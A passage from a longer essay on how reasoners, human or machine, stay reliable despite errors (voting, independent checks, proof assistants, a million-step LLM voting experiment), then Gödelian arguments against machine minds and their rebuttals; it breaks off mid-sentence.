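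How much work errors add depends on when the reasoner can find them. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of being wrong, and a tester that never errs checks only the finished chain, so the reasoner must start again after each failure. A chain of 100 steps then takes 2.7 attempts on average, or about 273 steps of work. If the tester can check each step as it is made, the reasoner repeats only the wrong steps, and the same chain takes about 101 steps. A chain of 1,000 steps takes about 23 million steps of work if the tester checks only the finished chain, compared with about 1,010 if it checks each step.

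Often there is no such tester, and all anyone can do is repeat the step and compare the results. If three people try each step independently and the majority decides, the majority is wrong only when at least two of them are. With an error rate e of 1 per cent, and assuming that people who go wrong all give the same wrong answer, this happens with probability

3e²(1 − e) + e³ ≈ 0.03%

and the chance of completing 100 steps correctly rises to 97 per cent.

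That calculation treats every error as random. If half the errors are instead systematic, so that everyone makes the same mistake on one step in 200, the majority will also be wrong on those steps.

| Tries at each step | All errors independent | Half the errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 37% |
| 3 | 97% | 60% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 61% |
| No limit | 100% | 61% |

After three tries, further repetition is almost useless against shared errors. Replacing one of the three people with someone who has different habits would be better, even if that person makes more mistakes overall.

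Repeating every step is also wasteful, because later steps can reveal earlier mistakes. Mathematicians have studied this through a guessing game that Alfréd Rényi and Stanisław Ulam proposed independently. One player thinks of a whole number from 1 to 1,000,000, and the other tries to find it by asking yes-or-no questions. Twenty questions are enough if all the answers are true, since each can halve the range. Ulam asked how many are needed if the first player may lie once.

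The obvious method is to ask everything twice, and a third time if the answers differ, which takes up to 41 questions. A counting argument suggests that far fewer might do. With q questions there are 2<sup>q</sup> possible strings of answers. Each secret number can produce q + 1 of them, one with no lie and one for each question on which the lie could fall. Different numbers must never produce the same string, so

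1,000,000 × (q + 1) ≤ 2<sup>q</sup>

Suppose a searcher must identify a number from one to a million by asking yes-or-no questions, and one answer may be a lie. With q questions, each number can produce q + 1 different sequences of answers, because the lie can occur at any question or not at all. The searcher can be certain of the number only if one million times q + 1 is at most 2^q, the total number of possible sequences. Twenty-four questions are too few, because 25 million is more than 16.8 million. Twenty-five questions meet the condition, and Andrzej Pelc proved in 1987 that they are enough. Since 20 questions are enough when every answer is true, allowing for one lie requires five more.

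In most reasoning, nobody limits the number of mistakes in advance. In *Computing with unreliable information*, Feige, Peleg and colleagues (1990) studied a more realistic model, in which each answer has a fixed chance of being wrong, independently of the others. If that chance is one in ten, a searcher who halves the range 20 times, asking each question once, succeeds only 12 per cent of the time. Asking each question seven times and going with the majority raises this to 95 per cent, but takes 140 questions, and the number of repetitions has to grow with the range.

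Feige, Raghavan and colleagues (1994), in *Computing with Noisy Information*, worked out how many questions various problems require under these conditions. In a search of an ordered list, errors multiply the number of questions only by a constant, however long the list is. One way to do this is to keep asking whether the number lies in the current range and go back to the previous range if the answer is no, so that a wrong turn adds a few questions instead of ruining the whole search.

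Some problems do not allow this kind of recovery. Suppose the task is to decide whether an odd or an even number of n switches are on, and any look at a switch may give a wrong reading. Misreading a single switch reverses the answer, and the other switches would not reveal the mistake. The number of looks has to grow in proportion to n log n, so each switch needs more looks as the number of switches increases. Evans and Pippenger (1996), in *Lower Bounds for Noisy Boolean Decision Trees*, showed that this is true for the average arrangement of switches as well as the worst one. A long calculation with no checks along the way is more like the switch problem than the guessing game.

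So far the votes have been counted perfectly, but people who compare answers can make mistakes in comparing them. John von Neumann examined this problem in the 1950s for machines built entirely from unreliable parts. Suppose that a voting component takes three independent inputs, each wrong with probability η, and itself gives the wrong output with probability ε. Its total error rate is

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

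If each component has an error rate ε of 1 per cent, errors stop accumulating and the output's error rate settles at about 1.03 per cent, however many layers of voting there are. The final answer still can't be more reliable than the last component. If ε is more than one in six, voting can't correct errors as fast as the components add them, and the output's error rate approaches 50 per cent as layers are added.

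The simple version requires three copies of everything at each layer, so von Neumann then designed a version that carries each signal on a large bundle of wires. Both versions need the parts to fail independently. His result removes the objection that human reasoning can't be a reliable search without an infallible judge, because fallible people can correct one another's mistakes, except those they all make.

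### Errors in the tester

A tester that is right 99.9 per cent of the time sounds trustworthy. But if only one candidate in a million is right, the search will come across about 1,000 wrong candidates that pass for every right one. Let r be the share of candidates that are right, a the chance that a right one passes, and f the chance that a wrong one does. The chance that an accepted answer is right is

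r × a ÷ (r × a + (1 − r) × f)

A search can give wrong answers almost every time even when its tester rarely errs. If one candidate in a million is right, and the tester accepts every right candidate and one in 1,000 wrong ones, only about 0.1 per cent of the candidates it accepts are right.

Further checks greatly reduce f if their errors are independent. Two checks lower it to one in a million, and three to one in a billion.

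| Share of candidates that are right | One check | Two checks | Three checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 50% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 99.9% | Over 99.99% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 99.99% | Over 99.99% |

A search with a good generator needs less accurate checks. An expert who proposes few bad ideas can rely on a single check that would be useless to someone guessing at random. This may be why mathematicians can get by with imperfect checking of one another's work, since they rarely see a proof put together by chance.

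Requiring a candidate to pass every check makes the search more likely to reject a correct one. But if each of three checks rejects a tenth of the correct candidates, 73 per cent still pass all three, and the search takes only about 37 per cent longer.

Shared errors limit how much extra checks can help. If one wrong candidate in 10,000 has a flaw that every check misses, no more than 1 per cent of accepted answers in the first row of the table will ever be right. The last-digit tester in the earlier factoring example will accept 3 × 7 = 21 in place of 91 however often it runs. A different kind of check, such as comparing remainders after division by 9, would catch the mistake, because 21 leaves 3 and 91 leaves 1.

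In a few cases mathematicians can guarantee that checks are independent. Each round of the Miller–Rabin test looks for evidence that a number is not prime by doing a calculation with another number, chosen at random. For any number that is not prime, each round has at most a one in four chance of missing this, so the chance that ten rounds all miss it is less than one in a million. People can't randomize which errors they overlook, so their repeated checks may not be independent.

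A search that picks the candidate with the highest score also favours candidates that the tester has overrated. Suppose that every candidate is worth 50 points, but the scores contain random errors with a standard deviation of 10. On average, the best score will be about 65 among ten candidates, 82 among 1,000 and 99 among a million, although the chosen candidate is still worth only 50.

### When looking further ahead makes things worse

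Game programs usually choose a move by looking several moves ahead, estimating who is winning in each position they reach, and assuming that both players will pick the moves that look best for them. From 1979 onwards, the computer scientist Dana Nau showed that in some games, looking further ahead makes the choice worse if the program treats its estimates as correct. Most programmers had assumed that looking further ahead would improve the choice.

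A simplified game shows how this can happen. Each position has two possible moves, and a position is won for the player to move if at least one of them leaves the opponent in a lost position. Suppose that 62 per cent of positions at every depth are won for the player to move, and that the program's estimates are wrong for one position in ten.

A position is lost when both moves leave the opponent in a won position. A program that looks one move ahead recognises this only if it judges both resulting positions correctly. If it misjudges 10 per cent of positions, it gets both right 81 per cent of the time, so its error rate on lost positions rises from 10 to 19 per cent. Its error rate on won positions falls to 7 per cent, but the overall rate rises to 12 per cent. The overall rate rises again with each further move the program looks ahead.

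| Moves looked ahead | Positions judged wrongly |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 4 | 19% |
| 6 | 25% |

In practice, chess programs play better when they look further ahead, helped by two features of chess that the simplified game leaves out. Neighbouring positions resemble each other, so a player who is far ahead after one move is probably far ahead after another. Some lines of play also end in checkmate, which the program can recognise with certainty.

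Hansson and Mayer showed how much a search can depend on a few judgements that are certain. On the Eight Puzzle, they tested a program that searched a fixed number of moves ahead and moved towards the position with the lowest estimated distance from the goal. It seemed to choose better moves when it searched deeper, but a deeper search was also more likely to reach one of a handful of positions near the goal whose estimates were exact. Hansson and Mayer changed the estimates for 17 of the puzzle's 181,440 positions so that none of these was exact. The program soon stopped improving with depth, and eventually its moves were little better than random.

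Hansson and Mayer point out that most positions a search examines are no nearer the goal than its starting point, because most paths lead elsewhere. The usual defence of deeper search, that estimates are more accurate near the goal, therefore does not apply to most of those positions. Thinking for longer does not correct bad judgement if the extra thinking relies on the same judgement. A reasoner has to allow for the errors, as Hansson and Mayer's program did, or reach something it can check.

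### How people check proofs

Referees usually check new mathematics. Suppose that 30 per cent of submitted papers contain a serious error and that a referee notices it half the time. If the journal rejects the papers in which the referee notices an error and accepts the rest, about 18 per cent of accepted papers will still contain one. Adding a second referee reduces this to about 10 per cent if the two work independently, but leaves it at 18 per cent if the second misses everything the first missed. Referees from the same specialism share many assumptions, so the real figure probably lies between the two.

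Even a low error rate should make long proofs hard to check. Avigad defends what he calls the standard view, that an informal proof is correct only if mathematicians could in principle turn it into a derivation in a formal system. Even an easy theorem about whole numbers can need thousands of inferences when written out from the axioms of set theory. A referee who misjudged 1 per cent of inferences would have practically no chance of judging them all correctly. A shorter, informal proof doesn't help, because the referee has to fill in the missing steps. Yet mathematicians evidently do judge many proofs correctly, so Avigad concludes that the calculation must leave out ways they have of avoiding errors.

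*Proofs, Reliable Processes, and Justification in Mathematics* (Hamami, 2020) discusses a more sceptical conclusion, drawn by some philosophers and mathematicians, that a proof checked by a fallible person may be less reliable than a good method that proves nothing. For example, ten rounds of the Miller–Rabin primality test are wrong about a non-prime number less than once in a million times, and few people checking a long proof could guarantee so low an error rate. This comparison of error rates is hard to dispute, but most mathematical questions have no such test, and a proof also lets other people look for mistakes.

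Long proofs hold up better than the calculation suggests, partly because separate lines of argument can support the same claim. Viteri and DeDeo (2020), in *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths*, compare a single line of argument with two independent lines that lead to the same claim. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of error, one line of 20 steps goes wrong 18 per cent of the time, while two independent lines of 10 steps both go wrong only 0.9 per cent of the time.

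Viteri and DeDeo examined 48 proofs that mathematicians had written with Coq, a program that checks formal proofs, and turned each proof into a network of claims. A few claims in each network support hundreds of times as many others as the average claim does, which creates many routes between any two claims.

They then simulated a reader who starts with a mild bias towards believing each claim. The reader repeatedly reconsiders the claims, and becomes more confident in one if the claims it depends on seem true, or if its consequences do. Mathematicians also reason from consequences back to the claims that imply them. For instance, if a new set of axioms makes it possible to prove that 1 + 1 = 2, this is evidence for the axioms.

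At an error rate of 1 per cent per step, the simulated reader's belief in the final theorem was above 99 per cent for most of the 48 proofs, and the lowest was 93 per cent. The network for the four-colour theorem contains 12,407 claims. A single chain of that length would almost certainly contain an error, but the reader was 98.9 per cent confident in the theorem.

However, this figure measures belief, and the reader could be just as confident in a false theorem. Viteri and DeDeo acknowledge that a theorem with a faulty proof may have many plausible consequences, which would lead mathematicians to believe it "incorrectly but explosively". Someone would have to collect and compare invalid proofs to find out whether their structure is different. Viteri and DeDeo also found that too much trust in plausible consequences can lower overall confidence, because doubts about the conclusion then spread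 to everything it rests on. The study explains why mathematicians feel sure of long proofs, but not how often that confidence is justified. A second proof by an independent route is better evidence than confidence, because it multiplies the odds that the theorem is true.

### Proofs checked by a program

A proof assistant replaces most of the referee's judgement with a mechanical check. Mathematicians must write the proof in a formal language, and the program accepts it only if each inference follows the rules. Avigad notes that formal libraries now cover most undergraduate mathematics, and that people have formalised major results such as the Feit–Thompson theorem and the Kepler conjecture.

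A person may make thousands of mistakes while writing a formal proof without making the result unreliable, because a program checks the proof and rejects each mistake. The mistakes only waste time. The result can still be wrong if there is an error in the checking program, the computer, the axioms or the statement that the program checked.

The statement is the weakest of these. *Why Do We Believe Theorems?* (2014) quotes an argument that turning an informal proof into a formal one may lose reliability, because no machine can check that the person has read the informal version correctly. If someone formalized that reading, someone would have to check that too, and so on. Even careful reviewers missed mistakes in the Lean translations by Browning and colleagues. A proof of a mistranslated theorem can be valid and still prove the wrong thing. But a statement is usually much shorter than its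 proof, so people have far less to check.

*Why Do We Believe Theorems?* also claims that many proofs cannot be linked to any formal derivation because they depend on the meanings of their terms. A related worry is that the derivations of complex theorems might be too large for any physical machine. Avigad responds by pointing to the derivations that people have already completed, which answers the worry for those theorems but not for every theorem.

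*Accepted proofs* (2023) objects that Avigad's standard assumes formal derivations are infallible, and that under this standard a difficult result by Dustin Clausen and Peter Scholze would have become a theorem only when Lean confirmed it. Both objections confuse the existence of a derivation with somebody's check of it. On Avigad's view, the result was a theorem all along, and Lean gave people a better reason to think so. Lean could be wrong, but no definition of a theorem would prevent that.

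Larvor (2022) argues in *On the unreasonable reliability of mathematical inference* that Avigad's observations about how mathematicians avoid errors do not undermine critics of the standard view of what a correct proof is. So the practical methods for catching mistakes may work whichever side is right.

AI systems can use the same kind of tester. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that searches for proofs in Lean. AlphaProof is based on reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error (Google DeepMind, 2024). According to Nature Asia (2025), AlphaProof and a separate Google DeepMind program for geometry together solved four of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for secondary-school students, and equalled the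 score of a silver medallist.

Nature Asia reports that AlphaProof learned by looking for proofs of 80 million statements that a program had translated into Lean. Some of those translations were probably wrong, but this matters less in training than it would in a published theorem, because the system can still practise on a mistranslated statement. Lean rejects incorrect proofs, so the search can be reliable even if most of the steps the system proposes are bad.

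Much more machine-written mathematics has appeared since then, and Lean has checked only part of it. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many with proofs in Lean. OpenAI said that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's article *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. Readers of the checked results mainly have to make sure that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim, but in the other results they have to find mistakes in the reasoning themselves, as referees do.

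### A million steps without an error

Voting can replace a tester if the errors are independent enough. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tried this with the Towers of Hanoi in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. In this puzzle, the player moves a pile of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks this takes at least 2<sup>D</sup> − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 for 20 disks.

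In earlier tests, language models that had to write out the whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks and then failed almost completely. Meyerson and colleagues instead made a separate request for each move. They gave the model the current position, the previous move and a strategy for solving the puzzle, and asked for the next move and the resulting position. The system repeated each request until one answer was k votes ahead of every other.

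If the model gives the right answer with probability p, and all its wrong answers are the same, the right answer wins the vote with probability

1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)<sup>k</sup>)

The chosen model had an error rate of roughly one in 1,000. Requiring a lead of two votes would give a 35 per cent chance of getting every move right, and a lead of three would raise this to 99.9 per cent. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a lead of four would be enough for a billion steps.

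With a required lead of three votes, the system completed the puzzle without a wrong move. It used GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model. A more accurate model would have cost more in total, even if it had never made a mistake, because each of the many requests would have cost more.

Not all the errors were independent. In the full run, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than independent errors would explain, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. Two separate runs on a random sample of 10,000 moves never went wrong on the same move, but that sample was too small to rule out shared errors. If the model had a standing weakness on one move in 5,000, a sample of that size would include none of those moves about one time in seven, while the full puzzle would contain about 200 of them.

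Meyerson and colleagues reduced the problem by discarding very long answers and any in the wrong format, instead of trying to repair them. Answers of more than about 700 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models work with, were wrong about 10 per cent of the time, often because the model had started repeating itself. Discarding suspicious answers made little difference to the average error rate, but it removed some of the cases where several votes were wrong together.

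Voting works only if the right answer is more likely than any wrong one. If the model gives the right answer 40 per cent of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise, requiring a lead of three votes reduces the chance of success to 23 per cent. Requiring a larger lead would reduce it further. Voting also fails among people who share a misconception, such as the majority who choose the wrong cards in Wason's task.

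The experiment also involved little search. The strategy determined every move, so the model followed instructions a million times without ever having to find a solution. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish this kind of execution from insight and say they tested only execution. The result shows that small errors don't have to add up over a long chain, but not that voting can pick out a good plan when nobody has supplied one.

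*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) fits the experiment into a mathematical theory of how AI systems can check one another's work. It treats the voting as a form of cross-checking, but notes that the two are similar only in structure. The theory assumes that a check may give no answer but never a wrong one, whereas a vote can be wrong.

### Problems with no trustworthy tester

A search can be reliable despite many errors if it has a good tester, or several poor ones that fail independently, but for some problems people have neither.

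| Problem | What can test an answer | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Factoring a number | Multiplication | Slips, which repetition finds |
| Proving a formal statement | A proof assistant | The statement may not mean what people intended |
| Forecasting tomorrow's weather | Tomorrow's weather | One success may be luck, so it takes many forecasts |
| Choosing a policy for the next fifty years | Other people's judgement, and partial results | Shared assumptions, and no second attempt |
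| Settling a question in philosophy | Other people's judgement | Shared assumptions, with no result to wait for |

In the last two rows, the generator and the tester are often the same kind of mind. A person who finds an argument convincing may be the wrong person to check it, and critics with the same education may not do much better. Asking AI systems to criticise one another has a similar weakness. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* leaves debates between language models out of its main theory because the models argue persuasively and are sometimes confidently wrong.

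Records of past success are useful, but they can mislead if errors cluster. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Gans (2026) compares an AI system's knowledge to a bridge that rests on unevenly spaced pylons. If half the gaps are 2 metres long and half are 8 metres, the average gap is 5 metres. But someone at a random point on the bridge is over an 8-metre gap 80 per cent of the time, so the average gap people experience is 6.8 metres. Similarly, an average test score understates the errors people will meet if the test doesn't cover the gaps in proportion to their size. Gans writes about AI, but the arithmetic also applies to a human adviser with uneven knowledge.

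Nwadike and colleagues want researchers to judge AI reasoning by its intermediate steps as well as its final answers, since a model may simply have recalled a right answer. The difficulty is then in judging the steps. In mathematics a proof assistant can often do this, but in most other subjects someone has to decide whether one claim supports another.

Viteri and DeDeo included one such work in their study, Spinoza's *Ethics*, which presents a philosophy of nature and knowledge as numbered propositions with proofs. They extracted 572 claims and ran the same simulation. At a 1 per cent error rate, the simulated reader was 91 per cent confident in the conclusion, slightly below the lowest figure for the 48 mathematical proofs. Philosophers have argued about the *Ethics* since 1677 and cannot check its every inference in Coq, as mathematicians can with those proofs.

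## Does human fallibility defeat the Gödelian case against machine minds?

Critics who use the argument from human error think that people reason too badly to count as intelligent searchers, but other critics think that people reason too well for any machine to match them by searching for proofs. They argue that a mathematician can see the truth of statements that a given machine can never prove. If they are right, the constructive claim fails for the kind of general intelligence that people have. Their case rests on two theorems by Kurt Gödel that apply only to consistent systems, so human mistakes threaten it.

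### Gödel's two theorems

In 1931 Gödel, an Austrian logician, published two theorems about formal systems that include a modest amount of arithmetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* states them roughly as follows:

- First theorem: if such a system is consistent, there are statements in its language that it can neither prove nor refute.
- Second theorem: if such a system is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency.

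Gödel's proof constructs a statement of this kind. He represented formulas and proofs as numbers, so that a statement about numbers could also be a statement about proofs. For any such system F, he could then write a statement G that is true exactly when F has no proof of G. If F proved G, it could also prove that G has a proof, because checking a proof is only a calculation. But G is the statement that no such proof exists, so F would contradict itself. If F is consistent, it therefore has no proof of G, and G is true.

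The second theorem follows because this argument can be formalized in F, so F can prove "if F is consistent, then G". If F could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G, which no consistent F can do.

Neither theorem rules out a proof of G outside F. Anyone can add G to F as a new axiom, and the larger system proves it in one line, although that system has an unprovable statement of its own. People may also be able to show by other means that F is consistent. Some weaker theories are not subject to either theorem. Arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, for example, can prove or disprove every statement in its language.

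### The argument of Lucas and Penrose

The philosopher Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued that the first theorem refutes mechanism, the view that minds can be explained as machines. The physicist Roger Penrose made similar arguments in books published in 1989 and 1994. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A machine follows a finite set of rules, so some formal system F describes everything it can prove.
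2. If F is consistent and includes simple arithmetic, the machine cannot prove the statement G for F.
3. A human mathematician can see that G is true.
4. Therefore the mathematician can do something that the machine cannot, and she is not that machine.

The same steps apply to any proposed machine. In particular, if the mathematician were herself a consistent machine, she could see the truth of a statement that she, as that machine, could not prove.

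Lucas anticipated several replies. An engineer could add G to the machine's axioms, but the improved machine would have a new unprovable statement. The engineer could also program the machine to keep adding such statements without end, but this program would be a finite rule, so the argument would apply again. A random device wouldn't help, because Lucas allowed it to choose only between valid steps. He compared the dispute to a game in which the mechanist proposes a machine and Lucas looks for something it can't do. The mechanist can try again as often as he likes, but he must eventually settle on one machine.

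### Who knows that the machine is consistent?

In 1960 the philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out a gap in the third premise. Gödel's proof shows only that G is true if F is consistent, and both F and the mathematician can prove this conditional. To do better than the machine, she has to know that F is consistent. Lucas admitted that there was no absolute proof of a machine's consistency. "At best", he wrote, "we can say that the machine is consistent, provided we are."

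People have no general way to tell whether a system is consistent. For example, we could add Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, to the usual axioms of arithmetic. If the conjecture is true, all the axioms are true, so the system is consistent. If it is false, some even number is a counterexample, and a calculation from the usual axioms proves this, so the system contradicts itself. Anyone who could tell whether this system is consistent could therefore settle the conjecture, which mathematicians have worked on since 1742.

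Experts can also misjudge their own systems. In 1932 the logician Alonzo Church suggested to Gödel that the incompleteness theorems would not apply to a system Church had designed. Stephen Kleene and J. Barkley Rosser later proved the system inconsistent.

The gap would exist even if people never made mistakes, because a perfect reasoner would still need to know that F was consistent. But human errors make it harder to fill. If F is supposed to describe the mathematician's reasoning, including her mistakes, then any contradiction in what she asserts is a contradiction in F, so evidence of her mistakes is evidence that F is inconsistent.

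In 1967, Paul Benacerraf drew the more cautious conclusion that he might well be a Turing machine but be unable to find out which one. If he knew his own program and knew that it was consistent, he could prove a statement that the program can't prove, which is impossible if he is that program. So he can't know both. A mechanist can accept this, because a person can run on a program without being able to identify it. Lucas (2003), in *Satan stultified*, his rejoinder to Benacerraf, agreed that his own argument needed philosophical premises as well as mathematical ones.

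Gödel was also more cautious than Lucas. In a 1951 lecture he concluded that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or some problems about whole-number solutions of equations are absolutely unsolvable. He believed the first alternative because he thought human reason would be irrational if it asked questions it could never answer. But he recognised that his theorems did not rule out mechanism.

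Even this either-or conclusion depends on an ideal reasoner. The computer scientist Charlesworth (2019), in *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition*, objects that Gödel's argument for it assumes people are infallible and reason only by formal rules. If human reasoning were a formal system with even one contradiction, it would prove every statement, so no unprovable statement would remain. Gödel accepted that people's mathematical intuition is fallible, according to Hao Wang, a logician who knew him. His conclusion therefore seems to be about what human reason could do in principle, not what mathematicians actually do.

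### Turing on infallible machines

Alan Turing replied to this kind of argument more than a decade before Lucas published it. In the 1930s he accepted that mathematicians can recognise truths that a formal system cannot prove. After the Second World War, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing*, he came to think that mathematicians do not see such truths infallibly.

In a 1947 talk, Turing asked for "fair play" for the machine. A machine that must never be wrong will have to leave some questions unanswered. Its designers could instead let it give an occasional wrong answer, as mathematicians do when they try new techniques. He concluded that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent", and that the theorems set no limit on the intelligence of a machine that isn't expected to be infallible.

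Turing argued that the Gödelian argument relies on a double standard, because the machine has to prove G from its axioms while the mathematician only has to be convinced of it. A machine held to the mathematician's standard could assert G, or the consistency of F, on good but inconclusive evidence, though like her it would sometimes be wrong.

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, returned to the argument, which he called the Mathematical Objection. He agreed that any particular machine will answer some questions wrongly or not at all, but replied that nobody had proved that the human intellect was free of such limits. He added that people give too many wrong answers themselves to take much pride in a machine's mistake, and that outdoing one machine does not mean outdoing all of them.

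Lucas answered the last point that he was arguing about whether minds and machines are the same, not about which are superior. To model a mind, a machine has to be one particular machine, so one failure is enough to show that it differs from the mind. This is a fair answer, but it doesn't address Turing's first reply, that people may have blind spots of the same kind.

The philosopher C. H. Whiteley constructed a Gödel-style sentence for Lucas, "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* includes it among the objections to Lucas's argument. Lucas would contradict himself by asserting the sentence, while everyone else can see that it is true and say so. Yet nobody concludes that Lucas's mind works on different principles from everyone else's.

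Turing also distinguished errors of functioning from errors of conclusion. A machine makes an error of functioning when a fault causes it to depart from its design, and an error of conclusion when it prints something false. A machine with no faults could still print "0 = 1" if it were programmed to. More realistically, it might generalise from experience by a method that sometimes leads to false conclusions.

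A machine can follow its program exactly and still make mistakes, which removes a common reason for thinking that error-prone people cannot be machines. The model of the four-in-a-row board game does this when it misses winning moves. Similarly, a brain could always follow the laws of physics while its owner makes mistakes in logic.

### Correctable errors and ideal mathematicians

Lucas thought that human mistakes make people fallible rather than inconsistent in the relevant sense. He argued that people correct their contradictions when they notice them, whereas a machine with inconsistent rules would leave its contradictions uncorrected and could assert anything.

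Penrose also regarded mathematicians' errors as correctable, and thought the argument depends on what they can in principle recognise as true. He defended this with a Platonist account of mathematics, in which mathematical truths exist independently of anyone's thinking. On this view, the argument is about an ideal mathematician whose mistakes have all been corrected.

The philosopher Koellner asks whether the mathematical output of an idealised human mind could coincide with that of an idealised machine. Idealising both sides is fairer than comparing an ideal person with a real machine. But even if no machine could match the ideal mathematician, real mathematicians might still be machines that fall short of her.

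Correcting mistakes does not distinguish people from machines either. A program can check its conclusions for contradictions and, when it finds one, stop drawing further conclusions until it has withdrawn a doubtful assumption. People also fail to correct some mistakes. Mathematicians took eleven years to find the error in Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem, and they might never find a systematic error that they all shared.

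The philosopher David Chalmers raised a deeper problem with Penrose's argument in 1995. Penrose had argued that if a mathematician knew she was a particular machine and that her reasoning was sound, she could derive a contradiction, and he concluded that she was not a machine. Chalmers replied that her certainty about her own soundness is enough to produce the contradiction, whether or not she is a machine.

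Suppose a reasoner is certain that she never believes anything false, and that she believes whatever she has proved. Let G now be a statement that is true exactly when she does not believe G. She can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose I believe G. I believe nothing false, so G is true.
2. But G is true only if I do not believe it, so step 1 contradicts itself. Therefore I do not believe G.
3. This is exactly the condition for G to be true. Therefore G is true.
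4. I have now proved G, so I believe it, which contradicts step 2.

None of these steps mentions a machine. The reasoner can avoid the contradiction by giving up her certainty that she never believes anything false, and a fallible person has good reason to do that anyway. Penrose's argument therefore gives her no reason to conclude that she isn't a machine.

### Machines that change their minds

The logician Hartley Rogers suggested that a machine might adopt unproved statements as axioms and drop them if they led to a contradiction. Lucas replied that a machine with rules for doing this would still be subject to Gödel's theorem. In 1965 Putnam and the computer scientist E. Mark Gold independently published theories of machines that revise their answers, and their work shows what is wrong with this reply.

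Their machines work by trial and error. Suppose the question is whether a given program will halt or run forever. Turing proved in 1936 that no machine can always answer this correctly if it has to give a single, final answer. A trial-and-error machine first answers "does not halt" and then runs the program. If the program halts, the machine changes its answer to "halts" and never changes it again.

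| Program | The machine's answers | When the answer becomes final |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at its fifth step | "Does not halt" for four steps, then "halts" | At the fifth step |
| Counts upwards without end | "Does not halt" | At the start |
| Looks for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stops if it finds one | "Does not halt" unless it finds one | At the start, if Goldbach's conjecture is true |

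The machine changes its answer at most once for each program, and its last answer is correct. "Halts" is always final, but "does not halt" may change at any later step. No method can always tell when "does not halt" is final, because such a method would solve the problem that Turing proved unsolvable.

The trial-and-error machine can also settle the statements that Lucas relied on. The statement G for a system F is true exactly when a program that searches for a proof of G in F never finds one. If F is consistent, the machine immediately outputs "does not halt" for this program and never changes that output. It therefore gets G right for every consistent system.

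Gödel's theorem doesn't rule this out, because no formal system describes the machine's lasting answers. Suppose a program could list every program for which the machine's lasting answer is "does not halt". Anyone could then find out whether a program halts by running it while watching the list, since it would either halt or appear there. That would again solve Turing's problem, which is impossible. The first premise of Lucas's argument, that some formal system describes everything the machine can prove, is therefore false if "prove" means what is left after all corrections. Lucas wanted to judge mathematicians by that standard, so he has to judge machines by it too.

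Lucas could try a different statement. Suppose that a trial-and-error machine M gives revisable answers to every statement of arithmetic, and let S be a statement that is true exactly when M never settles on "true" for S. If M never settles on a falsehood, then S is true and M never settles on it. But to see that S is true, Lucas would have to know that M never settles on a falsehood. This is the gap that Putnam found, and it is worse here because this is harder to know than that a formal system is consistent.

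Trial and error has a drawback for a theory of intelligence as search. A search has to stop when its tester accepts a candidate, but the trial-and-error machine has no signal for when to stop on "does not halt". Someone who has to act on that answer cannot know whether the machine will later change it.

### A limit for reasoners who make mistakes

Charlesworth tried to find a limit on human reasoning without assuming that people are infallible. He notes that even Turing and Gödel made mathematical errors in their research. His theorem treats a reasoner as a function that gives each input at most one output, with inputs and outputs coded as numbers. Only the reasoner's first answer to a question counts, and the reasoner may give no answer at all. It can also be inconsistent and need not follow rules of inference.

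A simple version of the idea fails. One might expect to find a true statement that the reasoner could never call true. But a gullible reasoner who answered "true" to everything would call every true statement true, without understanding any of them. Charlesworth therefore has the reasoner choose between two opposite statements, that a certain program halts and that it does not. The theorem states that at least one of these must hold:

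- No computer program can accurately reproduce the reasoner's answers.
- There is a program for which the reasoner cannot choose the true statement.

If a computer program can reproduce the reasoner's answers, there is also a mechanical way to construct the troublesome question. The construction follows Turing's proof. Suppose that a program accurately simulates a mathematician called Anna. A programmer can use it to write another program, D, which finds out how Anna would answer the question whether D halts and then makes her wrong:

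- If she answers "D halts", D runs forever.
- If she answers "D does not halt", D halts.
- If she gives no answer, or an irrelevant one, D runs forever, so she has failed to choose the true statement.

The theorem also applies to a committee of experts, an AI system that picks its answers with pseudorandom numbers, and even a rock, which gives no answers. A person whose thinking depended on genuine randomness might fall under the first alternative instead, because perhaps no program could reproduce her answers.

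Charlesworth concludes that people can never fully comprehend their own reasoning. He takes his standard of comprehension from the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who held that people really understand something only when they can teach it to a computer. Either no program captures human reasoning, or people have a blind spot about the program that does.

This is a real limit on fallible reasoners, but it doesn't support Lucas. It doesn't show that people can do anything machines can't, and it is compatible with people being machines. It also shows very little about how well people reason, since failing to answer one question about an elaborate program correctly is enough to rule out "full" comprehension. Anna's colleague may be able to answer that question easily. Anna may even be able to correct herself, because if she first answers "D does not halt", she can run D and watch it halt, but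 under Charlesworth's rule only her first answer counts.

### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, replace the knowledge of consistency that Lucas needed with an assumption that people make about an AI system. Their theorem concerns three properties:

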